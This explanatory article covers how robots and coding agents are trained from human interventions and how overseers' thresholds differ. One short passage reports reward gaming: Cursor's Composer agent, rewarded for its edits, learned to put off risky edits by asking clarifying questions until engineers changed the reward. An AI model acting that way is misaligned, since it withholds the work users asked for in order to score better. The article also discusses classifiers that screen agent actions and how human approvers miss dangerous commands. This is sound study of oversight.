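# Training one policy from many overseers who intervene at different thresholds

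## How a policy learns from interventions, and how overseers differ

Interactive imitation learning is a family of methods for training robots, vehicles and software agents in which people, called overseers, watch a system act and can take control when it goes wrong. The system follows a policy, a learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In an intervention, an overseer takes over, steers the system out of trouble and hands control back. Engineers then use the record of the intervention to retrain the policy. An overseer's intervention threshold is the level of danger or accumulated error at which they take over, so a cautious overseer has a lower threshold than a permissive one. Silence is a period when the overseer watches without intervening.

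The early methods assumed one expert, but a fleet of warehouse robots or driverless taxis needs many overseers. The obvious approach is to merge their records and train a single policy on them, which will have some level of caution even though the overseers never agreed on one.

### Behavior cloning and DAgger

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to learn from people. A demonstrator performs the task while a computer records each situation and the demonstrator's action. A supervised learning algorithm then fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation, and nobody has to watch the policy while it trains. For example, a driving policy might learn to predict steering angles from camera images.

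When the policy runs on its own, its actions determine what it observes next. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the line that the demonstrator drove. The view from there is a little less like the demonstrations, so the next prediction is a little worse and the car drifts further. Researchers call this compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classic bound, which two of them had proved earlier. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits. The policy's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can then spoil all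 the remaining steps, since no demonstration covers the place where the policy has ended up. With an error rate of 1%, doubling the task from 20 steps to 40 raises the bound from 4 to 16.

Ross and colleagues saw the effect in two video games. In the first, a human steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple controller learned to imitate the steering. More demonstration laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In the second, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The player trained to imitate it often got stuck against the obstacle, a position that never appeared in its training data.

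Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Training begins with ordinary cloning. The learned policy then runs, the expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action, and these labels join the earlier data. A new policy learns from all the data, and the cycle repeats. The labels come to cover the situations that the learner gets into, including the bad ones. The bound improves to uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate that a policy can achieve on the situations the learners visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track.

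Later theory made the contrast less sharp. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) traced part of the quadratic penalty to how earlier analyses scored errors during training. If training scores the policy by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, and the expert follows one fixed rule that the policy can represent, then plain cloning's penalty also grows only in proportion to T. They proved that DAgger-style interaction cannot beat plain cloning without further assumptions.

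That reassurance does not extend to continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel or moving a robot arm. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic cloned policy can make errors in operation that are larger than its errors on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even in systems that damp small disturbances by themselves. More elaborate policies did better in their simulations, especially those that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time. Still, the proof is a good theoretical reason for people who train physical machines to keep collecting corrections in the states that the learner reaches.

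### Human-gated and robot-gated control

DAgger asks the expert to name the right action without being in control. In its simplest form, the system never carries out the expert's action. In another form, the system chooses randomly at each step, with weighted odds, between the expert's action and the policy's. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued that both arrangements make the labels worse. People rely on feedback to steer, so a driver whose steering input works only some of the time experiences something like a lag in the controls, tends to overcorrect, and may end up teaching a style of driving that is not their own.

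In HG-DAgger, where HG stands for human-gated, the policy drives until a human expert judges that it has left the set of acceptable states. The expert then takes over, keeps uninterrupted control while bringing the system back to a safe region, and returns control by hand. The variable g equals 1 when the expert judges the state to be outside the acceptable set, and 0 otherwise. The system carries out g times the human's action plus (1 − g) times the policy's action. Only the steps with g = 1 are added to the training data, which starts as a set of ordinary demonstrations.

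Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavioral cloning on a car that had to weave between parked vehicles on a two-lane road. Each method started from 10,000 recorded expert actions and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures. The real-car test used only five obstacle layouts, which they acknowledged were too few to prove much, but HG-DAgger also did best in the larger set of simulated runs. They restricted the method to settings in which a person can recognize danger and react to it quickly.

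The HG-DAgger rule is still in use. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, trained household robots from corrections and compared several ways of using the same kind of record. On a simulated strawberry-picking task, the HG-DAgger rule led to 92.8% success after four rounds, while cloning everything in the record, including the policy's own unsupervised steps, led to 10.8%. On a second task, with a large pretrained policy, the success rates were 90% and 88%. Treating whatever the overseer let pass as a good example can therefore be almost harmless or ruinous, and these two results don't tell us which to expect on a new task.

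A drawback of human gating is that the overseer has to watch the whole time. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) also points out that long stretches of expert control may take the system far from the states the policy would visit by itself, so the expert is responsible for keeping the corrections relevant.

HG-DAgger also produces a warning level, and the assumption of a single expert matters most here. The policy consists of several neural networks trained on the same task, and Kelly and colleagues define its "doubt" as the spread of their outputs. They compute the variance of each component of the action and take the length of the resulting vector. Doubt tends to be high in situations that the training data cover poorly. The system logs the doubt each time the expert takes over. The warning level, τ, is the mean of the last quarter of the log, because the late entries come from policies that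 most resemble the finished one. In simulation, runs that began in states with doubt below τ had about a twelfth of the collision rate and a twentieth of the road-departure rate of runs that began above it. Kelly and colleagues used τ to judge the finished policy, not to choose actions during training, and suggested that a future system could pass control to a more conservative controller whenever doubt exceeds τ.

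With one expert, τ estimates how uncertain the policy typically is when that person takes over. With several, it is an average that may describe none of them. Suppose one overseer's takeovers cluster around a doubt of 0.2 and another's around 0.6. If each supplies half of the entries, τ is 0.4, a level at which neither takes over. If the cautious overseer steps in three times as often, τ falls to 0.3. If the permissive one worked the final shifts, τ is 0.6 and the cautious one has no influence on it. τ therefore depends on the shift schedule as well as the overseers' views of risk. Errors of this size matter, because Kelly and colleagues found that raising τ by a fairly small factor made their risk map show dangerous areas as safe, while lowering it made the map far too conservative.

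In robot-gated methods, the robot, not the overseer, decides when to ask for help. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot requests help when a state is unfamiliar or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task, and the supervisor chooses only a budget. With a budget of 5%, the cutoffs are set at the most unfamiliar 5% and the riskiest 5% of the states visited so far. People don't have to watch constantly, and everyone on the team answers requests that follow the same rule, but that rule may match nobody's judgment. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compared a fixed uncertainty cutoff with a human's actual takeovers in a driving simulator. The cutoff triggered no request when the car ahead turned suddenly, and later triggered one on a curve where the human trusted the policy.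 The paper's own method uses an initial batch of human-gated runs to learn a stand-in for the human's takeover rule. The stand-in gives high scores to actions far from the ones the human chose. A stand-in fitted to several people at once would again be a blend of their rules.

### Three differences between overseers

Overseers differ in when they step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, found that novices stepped in earlier than experienced users watching identical robot behavior. One person's threshold can also change. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model the threshold as a limit on recently accumulated error, and the limit rises when the overseer is distracted. This is one of several formal models of when people take over.

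A takeover does not always signal danger. Engineers at Porsche and their academic partners work on a cruise function that sets a car's speed from map data. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) report that most interventions in an earlier road study of this function were matters of taste, such as a wish to brake later before a lower speed limit. Individual drivers consistently intervened in a few particular curves but not in similar ones. Schwager and colleagues argue that interactive imitation learning works well only with consistent interventions, and that nobody can expect those from ordinary drivers, so they chose to adjust the speed profile place by place instead.

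Overseers also differ in how well they correct. Whatever a person does after taking over becomes the label, including any mistakes. The Porsche algorithm allows for two common faults. It adjusts for lateness by extending each pedal intervention backward along the road, by at most three seconds' worth of distance, and then for overreaction by setting the new speed halfway between the driver's profile and the original one. Merging many people's corrections tends to average out random unsteadiness, but it doesn't remove a bad habit that most of them share. In their survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that adding corrections to the data helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

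Overseers who intervene at the same moment and correct equally well may still choose different solutions. If a car is heading for an obstacle in the middle of a wide road, one overseer may always pass on the left and another always on the right. A policy that minimizes its average squared error on their merged record will steer between the two, straight at the obstacle. Some newer policies can represent several strategies at once. Gao and colleagues cite an insertion task with a one-millimeter tolerance on which one such method, which scores candidate actions and picks a good one, succeeded 83.3% of the time, against 6.7% for squared-error regression. Even these policies can switch from one strategy to the other halfway through a maneuver.

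The raw record of interventions mixes together an overseer's strictness, skill and preferred way of doing the task. Ai and colleagues had three operators correct a robot arm as it hung mugs on a rack. In the first round, one operator was in control for 34.6% of the running time and the other two for about 16% each. That operator may have been more cautious, but working more slowly or preferring a longer way of hanging the mug would produce the same figure. The share of time under human control is therefore not enough to separate strictness from skill.

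### Two overseers and one policy

In a small example that isolates the effect of thresholds, danger is a whole number that starts at 0 and rises by one at every step while the policy is in control. Overseer A takes over at danger 2 and overseer B at danger 6. Each watches 100 runs.

The example needs several assumptions:

- The policy stays the same throughout the 200 runs, and the learner observes the danger level exactly.
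- Both thresholds are fixed, and neither overseer reacts late.
- A and B correct equally well and in the same way, so that only their thresholds differ. Each corrective action lowers danger by one.
- Both bring the system back to danger 1 and hand over there, which ends the run.
- Initial demonstrations cover danger 0 and 1, where the right action is to carry on with the task.
- The engineers merge the records without noting who supplied what.

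The 200 runs then produce these counts:

| Danger | A's runs that get there under policy control | A takes over | B's runs that get there under policy control | B takes over | Pooled takeover rate | Corrective actions on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 200 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
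| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 |

Several methods treat the absence of an intervention as approval. Schwager and colleagues describe one, Expert Intervention Learning, which reinforces the states in which nobody intervened and penalizes those around a takeover. The simplest version estimates the chance of a takeover at each danger level and uses it as a cost function, a learned score of how bad it is to be at that level. On these data, danger 2 gets a score of 50% and danger 3, 4 and 5 get zero, so the model learns that levels 3 to 5 are safer than level 2.

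No overseer believes this. It happens because A's runs never get past danger 2, so all the data on danger 3, 4 and 5 comes from B, who does not mind those levels. The result is worse than a compromise between the two overseers. A policy that reaches danger 3 can return to safety only through danger 2, where the penalty is high, whereas staying between 3 and 5 carries no penalty. Training therefore favours staying at levels A would never have allowed. Counting the recovery steps as bad too, as Expert Intervention Learning largely does, narrows the gap but does not close it. Of the 300 steps recorded at danger 2, 200 would then be bad (67%), against 100 of 200 (50%) at each level from 3 to 5.

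The pooled rate at each danger level covers only the runs that are still going. At least in a world this simple, we can fix the problem by measuring the share of all runs that have ended in a takeover by the time danger reaches each level. That share is 0% at levels 0 and 1, 50% from 2 to 5, and 100% at 6. It never falls as danger rises, and it is easy to interpret. For example, half of the overseers would have stepped in by danger 3. This method works here because danger only rises until someone takes over. Recording who supervised each run would also work, since A's and B's records are each consistent on their own.

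A policy trained the HG-DAgger way learns only from the demonstrations and the corrective actions. At danger 0 and 1, the demonstrated action is to carry on. At danger 2, there are 200 recorded actions, 100 from each overseer, and all of them lower the danger. B's 100 come from recoveries that start at 6 and pass back through 5, 4, 3 and 2, lowering the danger at each level. B also let the danger rise through 2, 3, 4 and 5 on each of 100 runs, but those 400 steps without intervention are not used as labels. The training data contain no examples of carrying on beyond danger 1, so the policy starts correcting at 2.

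With the same people and the same runs, the first method yields a policy that carries on at danger 5, and the second yields one that turns back at danger 2. Which overseers' caution the policy learns therefore depends on how the training method treats moments when an overseer doesn't intervene. Cloning everything on record falls in between, because at danger 3 to 5 the data would contain as many examples of carrying on as of correcting.

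The cautious outcome is partly due to the assumption about when overseers hand back control. If B had worked alone and brought every run back to danger 1, the policy would still start correcting at 2, even though B tolerated everything below 6. If B, still alone, had handed back at danger 4, the only corrective actions would be those at 6 and 5, and the policy would probably start correcting at 5. With A's 100 runs added to either record, the policy would start correcting at 2.

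## Novices and experts supervising a tunnel robot and a coding agent

The thresholds of overseers A and B were assumed for the example. To measure the thresholds of real people, researchers have to show all of them the same robot behavior, since otherwise differences in when they intervene may come from the robot. Jiang and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University, did this with 27 staff and doctoral students. They used a questionnaire about experience with robots, AI and similar simulators to class 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced.

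### One robot and 27 overseers

Each participant supervised a simulated tracked robot in four tunnels. The robot explored by itself and had to cover as much unknown ground as possible within a time limit. The participant watched its camera feed and a map that grew as it moved. They could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to, which ended the session. Jiang and colleagues later ran the simulation forward from that moment to see how much ground the robot would have covered with the participant's help.

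Jiang and colleagues had recorded the robot's behavior beforehand and built a failure into every tunnel. In three tunnels the robot got stuck in a narrow passage, at a dead end or beside an obstacle. In the fourth it kept moving, but late in the run it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. They timed each intervention against a baseline, the moment when the robot had spent 10 seconds at the failure point without progress.

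Intermediate and experienced users both waited until closer to the designed failure than novices did. The published sums of squares imply that novices acted about a minute earlier on average, but timings within one group and tunnel had a standard deviation of nearly two minutes, so the groups overlapped a good deal.

The participants' explanations suggest that much of the gap came from different knowledge of the robot. Novices reacted to visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, being close to a wall or retracing its path. Experienced users knew that the robot often frees itself, so they gave it time. One of them said after a run that the robot would probably have corrected itself if they had been more patient. Two people who want the same outcome and dislike risk equally will have different thresholds if only one of them knows what the robot can recover from. The novice's threshold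 may rise after a few weeks on the job.

The limit of one intervention per tunnel may have widened the gap. Someone who can set only one waypoint has a reason to save it, and experienced users may have understood this better than novices. Jiang and colleagues plan to allow repeated interventions in later work.

The groups also differed in how well they corrected the robot. Experienced users tended to point it away from the failure. Novices and intermediates often set the waypoint at an unhelpful angle, which caused detours, and in the first tunnel they directed the robot into the narrow passage. The robot covered more ground after help from experienced or intermediate users than it did alone. It did not cover significantly more after help from novices (p = 0.13), and some novice interventions reduced the ground it covered. In the tunnel where the robot never got stuck, it did better alone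 than with human help, because only a few participants noticed the mistake it eventually made.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well their interventions worked. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, experienced users at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2. A training method that weighted each person's corrections by their confidence would give novices about as much influence as experienced users, and would give less to intermediates, whose interventions worked better than the novices'.

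In this study, the most cautious group also made the worst corrections. If engineers pooled such records, novices would supply many of the corrections made early in a problem, and people who knew the robot better would supply most of the later ones. A policy trained on the pooled records might therefore learn to react early and make poor corrections.

### Testing the statistics

The timing result comes from an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the scatter within the groups. The 27 participants supplied four timings each, or 108 in all. The analysis estimates an average for each of three groups in each of four tunnels, and subtracting these 12 averages from the 108 timings leaves the 96 residual degrees of freedom that Jiang and colleagues report. This number would be right if 108 people had each watched one tunnel. But someone who is impatient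 in one tunnel is probably impatient in the next, so we learn less about novices in general from four timings of one person than from one timing each of four people.

Jiang and colleagues call their analysis a mixed design. Such a design would split the 96 degrees of freedom into 24 for differences between people (27 people minus 3 groups) and 72 for differences within people, and would use the 24 to test the effect of expertise.

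How much this matters depends on how consistent people are. Let ρ be the correlation between one person's timings in different tunnels, once the effects of tunnel and group are removed. The average of four timings from one person then has 1 + 3ρ times the variance of an average of four unrelated timings. The reported F statistic for expertise, 5.35, must shrink by the same factor:

| Correlation ρ | Corrected F | p-value with 24 degrees of freedom |
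|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.35 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 3.34 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 0.14 |

The published p-value is 0.006, but a correlation ρ of only 0.2 is enough to raise it above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A ρ of zero would mean that nobody has a characteristic threshold, so if people do have them, ρ should be positive. The evidence that expertise affected where people placed their waypoints is weaker still, because the F of 3.40 gives a p-value of 0.05 even when ρ is zero.

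Some other findings are also less secure than they look. Jiang and colleagues say that novices' timings varied less than other people's, but they also report no significant difference in spread on Levene's test. The comparison between novices and the unaided robot also has 96 residual degrees of freedom, this time with the robot as a fourth group. That number fits one unaided run per tunnel, so the analysis compares 44 novice runs with 4 robot runs and could easily miss a real benefit or harm.

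The published figures for explored area also conflict. Intermediate and experienced users reportedly explored more than both novices and the robot, with p < 0.001. But the overall test of the four groups gives F = 2.97 and p = 0.036, and with an F that small, no comparison between two groups can have a p-value below about 0.004.

Only five participants were experienced users, because few people know the simulator well, so one unusually patient person could noticeably shift that group's average. The difference in timing between novices and intermediates doesn't depend on those five. Confidence ratings exist for only 19 people, including 7 of the 11 novices, which is too few to show that novices and experienced users are equally confident. The finding that novices intervene early is plausible and fits their own explanations, but confirming it would require a larger study with the right analysis.

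### A robot that learns when to ask

After the sessions, most of the 27 participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help rather than leave them to notice trouble. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used the tunnel data to train a robot that asks. Unlike ThriftyDAgger, the new method takes into account whether a person's help is likely to be useful.

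To simulate people for training and testing it, they built a novice model and an expert model from the records of the 27 participants, assigning each intermediate participant to one of the two groups based on performance. Each model is a set of small decision trees that predicts where a person would place a waypoint. Its inputs include the robot's position and speed, recent signs of how well the robot is performing, and a local map of obstacles. They also measured how far from the robot each group tended to place waypoints. Each simulated run draws one distance from the relevant group's range and keeps it throughout, so simulated novices differ from one another as well as from simulated experts.

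These models reproduce where people send the robot, but not when they would have stepped in. The simulated users answer every request immediately, so their behavior does not reflect the difference in timing that was the main finding of the first study.

The help-seeking policy learns by offline reinforcement learning, using recorded runs instead of trying out its own choices. At each moment it estimates the total future reward from asking for help and from carrying on, and picks the option with the higher estimate. Training lowers the estimated value of choices that are rare in the recordings, because there is little evidence about them. The same network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and after human help.

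The reward defines what counts as a good request:

- Each step earns +1 if the robot has explored new ground and −1 if it hasn't.
- A request that leads to an intervention and then to progress earns 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the newly explored area. As Δ is positive, this lies between 6 and 11.
- A request that leads to an intervention without progress costs 1.
- An unanswered request costs 1 if the robot then makes progress alone, and earns 1 if it stays stuck.

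The robot's threshold for asking depends on the points the designers chose for this reward and on a record of how useful people's waypoints have been. The participants' skill therefore has some effect on the threshold, but their caution has no direct effect, because the reward does not depend on matching when a novice or an expert would have acted.

Jiang and colleagues compared the policy with a fixed rule. Under that rule, the robot asks for help if it has moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds or has explored no new ground in 10 seconds. In 50 simulated runs for each kind of user, on maps that the policy had not trained on, the averages were as follows:

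| Simulated users | How the robot decides to ask | Area explored (m²) | Recovery time after a request (s) | Area explored per request (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Fixed rule | 199.0 | 70.5 | 8.3 |
| Experts | Learned policy | 232.0 | 29.1 | 21.1 |
| Novices | Fixed rule | 189.7 | 100.6 | 4.7 |
| Novices | Learned policy | 217.0 | 41.2 | 16.7 |

The learned policy helped both groups. The robot covered more ground with novices under the learned policy than with experts under the fixed rule, so in this simulator well-timed requests more than made up for poorer waypoints. Dividing area by area per request suggests that requests fell from about 24 to 11 per run with experts and from about 40 to 13 with novices. The robot still requested help slightly more often from novices than from experts, so it had not learned to stop requesting help from them.

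The same user models supplied some of the training data and simulated the users in the test, which probably inflates the policy's results. Jiang and colleagues separately tested whether the interventions themselves helped by replaying 40 situations with and without one. The robot explored 7.7 square meters more with an intervention.

They then tested the policy on a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised it for 10 minutes under each of three conditions while also checking labels on photographs. The robot explored 678 square meters with the learned policy, 596 with the fixed rule and 569 when it never asked for help. The learned policy made 10.7 requests on average, compared with 17.0 for the fixed rule, and participants reported a lower workload. Few participants were experienced, so the evidence that the policy suits experts comes almost entirely from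 simulation.

### Approving each step and watching for trouble

In the tunnels, experience seemed to make people wait longer before intervening. Records from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, show a more complicated change. Claude Code is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands for a user. The user can either approve each action before it happens or turn on full auto-approval and interrupt if something looks wrong.

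Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people who signed up after September 19, 2025 used full auto-approval and how often they interrupted the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

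Experienced users' higher rates of both auto-approval and interruption don't fit on a single scale of caution, because the first suggests that they are more permissive and the second that they are stricter. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. With step-by-step approval, the agent does nothing while the person is silent, whereas with auto-approval it carries on until the person objects.

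Suppose a new user and an experienced user both object to the same command. The new user rejects it at the prompt, while the experienced user has already let it start and has to interrupt it. They have the same standards, but only the experienced user adds an interruption to the log. Interruption rates can therefore measure strictness only among people who supervise in the same way. Describing an overseer of this agent takes at least two numbers, one for how much they check in advance and one for how bad things have to look before they step in.

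Anthropic suggests that interruptions may also rise because experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product's default settings pushed new users toward approving each action individually, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people discovering a setting they prefer. The figures also compare users with different amounts of experience, so they may partly reflect who keeps using the product.

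As with Porsche's cruise function, people often interrupted for reasons other than danger. In a sample of 500,000, which Claude itself classified, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. A training method that penalized whatever the agent was doing before each interruption would punish some good work.

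Counting only interruptions also misses most objections, about nine in ten in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, collected from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But once the agent had finished, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

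An account's age also isn't the same as skill. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated, on a five-point scale, how much each user seemed to know about the task. Each prompt set off about 12 actions by the agent in sessions with experts, compared with 5 in sessions with novices. This resembles the tunnel study, where people who knew more left the robot alone for longer. But much of the gap reflects other differences, such as the kind of work and the model in use. After adjusting for these, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up the scale, or about 40% from novice to expert. The ratings also depend partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so they aren't independent of how people supervise.

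People who approve an agent's actions step by step often do so without looking closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but that does not easily explain the decline within a session. Repeated requests can evidently raise a person's threshold for intervening within a single session.

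Anthropic presented these results as grounds for changing the product. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have by default used an automatic classifier that checks each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The February figures on auto-approval therefore predate the current default. Users can still interrupt, but for those who keep the default, one classifier now sets the threshold at which an action needs attention.

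### Training on what users do

Anthropic's study of autonomy uses the logs to describe how people supervise and does not report training a model on approvals or interruptions. Under its *Data usage* policy, the company does train new models on data from Free, Pro and Max accounts, including Claude Code sessions, if the user has left a setting on. Under its standard policy, it does not train generative models on code or prompts from commercial accounts. Permission to train on a session doesn't show that an interruption in it is a sign of failure.

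Other companies do train on comparable reactions. GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train on data from individual users of its Copilot coding assistant unless they opted out. The data include suggestions users accepted or modified, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reported that users then accepted more of the suggestions.

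Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company repeatedly releases a version of the agent, turns users' responses into rewards and trains the next version, sometimes within five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

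Cursor's method for training Composer pools the responses of everyone who used a given version. Part of Composer's reward once came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of its responses with edits fell sharply until the engineers changed the reward. An outsider might have attributed this caution to careful users, though no user had asked for it.

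In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, marked each stretch of a coding agent's work as positive, neutral or negative according to the user's feedback. Their best method trains the agent to make positive stretches more likely and negative ones less likely, and to imitate the neutral ones. The resulting agent solved 59.8% of the problems on a standard software-repair test, compared with 54.2% for an agent trained to imitate everything. The gain was larger on an internal test, from 14.8% to 28.1%.

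Averaged over three tests, imitating everything scored 41.8%, and leaving out the negative stretches lowered the score to 37.2%. Giving those stretches 80% of the normal weight worked best, at 44.4%. Work that a user disliked evidently still contains a lot worth learning, perhaps because one bad step can spoil an otherwise sound attempt. This is a problem for any method that treats an objection as applying to everything that led up to it. The labels also don't account for how demanding each user is, so the same work could be labeled negative in one session and neutral in another.

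In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent that operates websites. Participants could pause the agent or take over at any time. Guo and colleagues sorted them into four groups by how often they intervened, how many steps they took themselves, how late they stepped in and whether they handed control back. Some people rarely stepped in, but finished the task themselves when they did, while others made brief corrections and returned control. As with the coding agent, a single scale from cautious to permissive would not capture these differences.

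They then trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. A model trained on the pooled records was correct at 85.3% of steps. Because interventions are rare, always predicting no intervention has the same accuracy, but the trained model identified some of the interventions. Guo and colleagues also trained models on separate groups, and for two of the three groups tested, the group's own model best predicted when its members would intervene.

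Guo and colleagues left the most permissive group out of training and testing because its records contained no interventions to predict. The pooled model therefore learned when to involve a person only from people who intervened. The group that intervened rarely and kept control had only 11 intervention steps on record, and its own model did worse than the one trained on people who intervened often. They suggest that a model trained on more active users may work better for those who give little feedback. That would improve the predictions, but people who seldom object would get an agent that learned when to stop from people who object often.

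## Test drivers told when to take over at Tesla, Cruise and Waymo

The people who supervised the tunnel robot and the coding agents chose for themselves when to step in, but a company that employs its overseers can tell them when to do so. Developers of self-driving cars pay test drivers to sit in the car while the software drives, and the developers' instructions can matter more than any driver's own caution.

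### Project Rodeo

In October 2024, Business Insider described Project Rodeo, a group of Tesla test drivers working on Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. Business Insider interviewed nine current and former test drivers and three engineers, most of whom asked to remain anonymous.

A "critical intervention" team let the software drive and took over only to prevent a collision. Other drivers were told to take over when they felt uncomfortable, but supervisors sometimes criticized them for acting too early. A "golden manual" team followed the rules of the road strictly and used no driver assistance.

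According to *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024), a summary of the report, even drivers outside the critical-intervention team felt that to keep their jobs they had to let risky situations continue. Officially, they were to take over when they felt uncomfortable, but criticism from supervisors made them wait longer. One former tester's car came within three feet of a cyclist before he braked, and his trainer called the late reaction "perfect". John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard. A car that reaches the line at 25 miles per hour and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared, close to an emergency stop, stops about 9 meters past it. None of the people interviewed had been in a crash involving FSD.

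Other companies gave different instructions. Former staff of Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, told Business Insider that they had to take over as soon as the software went wrong. Former staff of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said it ran tests with late takeovers only on closed tracks. All these accounts come from interviews, and nobody has published takeover times that would show how much the companies' drivers differed in practice.

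Tesla's engineers wanted test drivers to wait before taking over because an early takeover hides whether the software was about to fail or correct itself. Suppose the software goes off track once every 100 miles and recovers by itself 19 times out of 20. Over 2,000 miles, drivers who take over immediately do so 20 times, and the record doesn't show which takeover prevented a crash. Drivers who wait take over once and record 19 successful recoveries.

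Experienced users of the tunnel robot also waited, but waiting too long there wasted only some exploration time, while on a public road it can injure someone who never agreed to take part in a test. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, and Alex Roy, formerly of the self-driving company Argo AI, objected to Tesla's practice on safety grounds. A driver who waits until a crash is close has little time to react, so a brief lapse of attention that would otherwise be harmless can cause a collision.

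Engineers can get some of the same information more safely. On a closed track, a driver can wait to take over without endangering the public. On the road, engineers can let the driver take over early and then simulate what the software would have done, as Jiang and colleagues did when they replayed the tunnel robot's runs with and without help. Engineers simulating city traffic, however, have to guess how other road users would have reacted.

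### What each instruction puts into the data

Each instruction produces a different record, even if the software and the roads are the same:

| Instruction | What the data contain | What the data lack |
|---|---|---|
| Take over only to prevent a crash (Tesla, critical intervention) | The software's mistakes, its own recoveries and some emergency maneuvers | Gentle early corrections, and objections to mistakes that threatened no crash |
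| Take over when uncomfortable (other Tesla drivers) | Corrections at many levels of danger | A consistent meaning for silence, since some drivers held back to avoid criticism |
| Drive by the book without assistance (Tesla, golden manual) | Ordinary lawful driving | The situations that the software gets itself into |
| Take over as soon as the software goes off track (Cruise) | Many early corrections | Evidence of whether the software would have recovered |
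| Allow late takeovers only on a closed track (Waymo) | Staged failures and late rescues | The unplanned behavior of public traffic |

The consequences depend on how engineers use the record of interventions. Braga reports that test drivers who waited to take over let cars run red lights, ignore stop signs and exceed speed limits. A method that treats the absence of a takeover as approval would count running a red light at an empty junction as good driving, because the critical-intervention driver had no reason to take over. A method that learns only from corrective actions, such as HG-DAgger, would not learn that running the light is acceptable. However, it would learn how to brake hard at the last moment and very little about how to avoid situations that require it.

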